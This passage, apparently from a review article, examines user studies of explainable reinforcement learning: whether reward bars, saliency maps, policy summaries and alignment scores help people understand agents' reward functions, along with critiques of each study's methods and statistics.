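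The feature ranking scores are puzzling. According to the fitted line, people in the grid experiment scored only 0.35 when the map had no distortion, which is about what random ranking should give under the printed formula. With worse maps, scores fell well below that, which random ranking can't explain. The researchers probably didn't calculate the score exactly as printed, and perhaps allowed ties. The correlations still show that better maps helped, but we can't tell from the scores how much people understood in absolute terms.

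### Reward bars and saliency maps

Anderson and colleagues studied how well people understood the strategy-game agent that overestimated the harm it would do to its allies. They recruited 124 university students, none of whom were computer science majors or had taken a course in AI. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted which of four objects the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw only the game. A second also saw reward bars, a chart of the agent's component Q-values. A third saw the game with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect those values, and a fourth saw the game with both.

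At the end, the students described in writing how the agent made its decisions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). But students who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher overall than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086). With about 30 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from either explanation alone.

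The marking scheme may have favoured students who saw the bars. It gave a quarter of the basic marks for each of four ideas, one of which was that the agent tries to maximise its score. The researchers had introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", so some students who mentioned this idea may have been repeating that description. Of the 46 students who mentioned it, 36 had seen the bars.

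More explanation did not reliably improve predictions. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the students with no explanation predicted correctly. At three others, students with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these three, a student without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some students with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

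Seeing bars may have helped students predict one decision, in which the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of protecting an ally. Of the 19 students who predicted this, 68 percent had seen bars, compared with about half of all the students. But chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in six.

The group that described the agent best was therefore not the best at predicting what it would do. This is consistent with the distinction between knowing a reward's features and knowing the behaviour it produces. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, so that people who don't need them can avoid the extra work.

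### Guessing an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues combined reward bars with policy summaries, which show an agent's behaviour at selected moments. Their method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects moments when the choice of action matters most. In the driving task, the importance of a state is

I(s) = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

If the best action is worth 17 and the worst action is worth 11, the importance is 6. If the worst action would instead cause a crash and is worth −40, the importance is 57, so the crash scene goes into the summary.

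The researchers recruited people online and analysed answers from 127 participants for a driving task and 159 for Pacman. Participants saw either these decisive moments or ordinary ones, with or without reward bars. They then judged which of two things an agent prioritised, such as speeding up or changing lanes, or said that it was indifferent.

Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both tasks. Showing decisive moments helped only in Pacman, and only when there were no bars. With bars, showing them was no better overall than showing ordinary moments.

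The combination may help when an agent's priorities are close. For example, one car received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often people recognised that the car preferred speed. With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moments | 18% | 44% |
| Decisive moments | 26% | 55% |

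The gap between 44 and 55 percent is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. In Pacman, one agent only slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills. No group recognised this more than 31 percent of the time, so even people given both explanations did no better than guessing.

The study may overstate the value of bars. People who saw bars looked at still images, while the others watched short videos, so the groups differed in more than whether they saw bars. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the question also suited the bars, which display the priorities that participants had to judge. In Pacman, the researchers had determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show.

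Knowing the reward function was not enough to predict what an agent would do. One Pacman agent received 1 point for an ordinary pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost, but it concentrated on pills because the maze contains so many of them. Someone who had memorised the reward correctly could easily have predicted that it would chase ghosts.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify an agent's whole goal. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, one each to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, and lose a life as fast as possible. Each participant answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation.

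| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Text and a chart of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Most of the reward chart's success came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the sign alone, and they recognised it 50.5 percent of the time. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30 percent. Saliency maps misled people, since the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

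Septon and colleagues found that people learned more from reward charts than from videos, while Towers and colleagues found the opposite. The most likely reason for the difference is that the bars in Septon and colleagues' driving and Pacman charts had names, such as "change lane". Towers and colleagues' chart of future rewards showed how much reward was coming and when, but not what it was for, so people had to match a pattern of numbers to a goal.

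### Words against charts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people understand the same reward information better in words than as numbers or a chart. Towers and colleagues come closest, but the formats they compared also differed in content, so a sentence about the next action may fail to reveal a goal because it leaves out what happens later, rather than because it is in words. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) compares types of explanation for their effects on performance, workload and trust, but its subject is broader than rewards.

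The older Connect 4 experiment has the same problem. Sentences helped novices more than numerical values did, but the sentences described the board rather than the values. A direct test could show the four component differences for the overtaking car to one group as a chart, to another as a table and to a third as a sentence, then ask everyone to predict what the car will do on a wet road.

### Experts choosing between two rewards

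In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested whether 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all of whom had done research in the field, could understand a reward by reading it. The task was a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible.

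The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Practitioners compared two rewards at a time and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. When they saw only the rewards and the ranked trajectories, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. Six of the 11 practitioners, or 55 percent, did no better than chance. That figure makes the result look worse than it is, because someone guessing in four rounds would get at most two right 69 percent of the time. But 65 percent is still poor for specialists reading a reward with two yes-or-no inputs.

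In a second condition, they also saw an alignment score for each reward. The score compares the expert's ranking with the ranking the reward would produce:

score = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the expert. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

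Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a car that gets 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes one time in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree on five of the six pairs these four options form, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the compared runs have the same starting conditions, so two equivalent rewards get the same score even if one looks far more complicated.

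A third condition added a chart with lines connecting each trajectory's place in the two rankings.

| What the practitioners saw | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Alignment scores as well | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Scores and a chart | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in choices and workload were significant, but the differences in time were not after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The times also exclude time spent ranking the trajectories. The chart hardly changed the choices, although 73 percent of the practitioners liked the condition with the chart best. One said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not".

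Ninety-one percent of participants reported that the conditions with a score improved their understanding of the rewards, but the study didn't test whether they understood them better. A practitioner could choose well by picking the reward with the higher score, without knowing why it was higher. The score is useful for selecting a reward, but someone repairing one needs to know which component is wrong. The score also depends on the expert's ranking, which in this experiment came from the task's true measure of success and so contained no mistakes.

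### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In several of these studies, people's ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Reward bars improved people's answers about the driving agents but didn't raise their confidence or satisfaction. In Pacman, satisfaction was about 5.4 out of 7 whether people saw bars, decisive moments or both, although people who saw bars answered more accurately.

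Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood an explanation and how often they identified the goal. More confident answers were more often correct for the videos but less often correct for the text about the next action.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how a team of agents coordinated. But people showed only a limited preference for it over separate flowcharts for each agent, which may be because they were familiar with flowcharts. Similarly, the treasure hunters described earlier did better with one kind of justification but trusted another more.

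The reward designers are the exception, since they preferred the conditions in which they chose best. Their score made the decision easier as well as more accurate. People can feel when a decision is easier, but they need somebody to tell them whether they have understood a reward correctly. This may be why ratings follow effort more closely than understanding. Septon and colleagues suggest looking for ways to show people what they have misunderstood.

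Effort is also hard to judge from a single explanation. Merker and colleagues suggest that their robot's explanations didn't significantly reduce workload because every teacher had to give the same number of demonstrations. They expect workload to fall when teachers can stop early. Similarly, a full list of weights might be tiring to read once but save an operator a week of puzzling over the robot's behaviour.

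### Small tasks and single weights

The rewards in these experiments were small. The cars' rewards had three named components, the Pacman agents' rewards had four, and the heat maps had at most eight regions. People understood less as features were added, so the same explanations may not work for a reward with hundreds of terms. The exact information bottleneck method also slows down considerably as the number of cells grows, although faster approximations exist.

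Most of the rewards were also simple sums, which the feature ranking test requires. In the reward that makes a self-driving car stop only for pedestrians with dogs, neither "pedestrian" nor "dog" has its own weight, so the two have no correct ranking. Someone who understood the mistake perfectly could explain it in a free response or predict that the car would hit a loose dog, but could not show that understanding in a ranking.

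The participants were more varied than the tasks. Anderson and colleagues recruited students, 78 percent of whom had played strategy games for at least ten hours, while most of the other studies recruited adults online. Few participants had any experience with the agents they were judging, and none would be affected if they misunderstood them.

Participants also answered soon after seeing the explanations. Testing them again a week later would show whether they still remember what the agent is trying to do.
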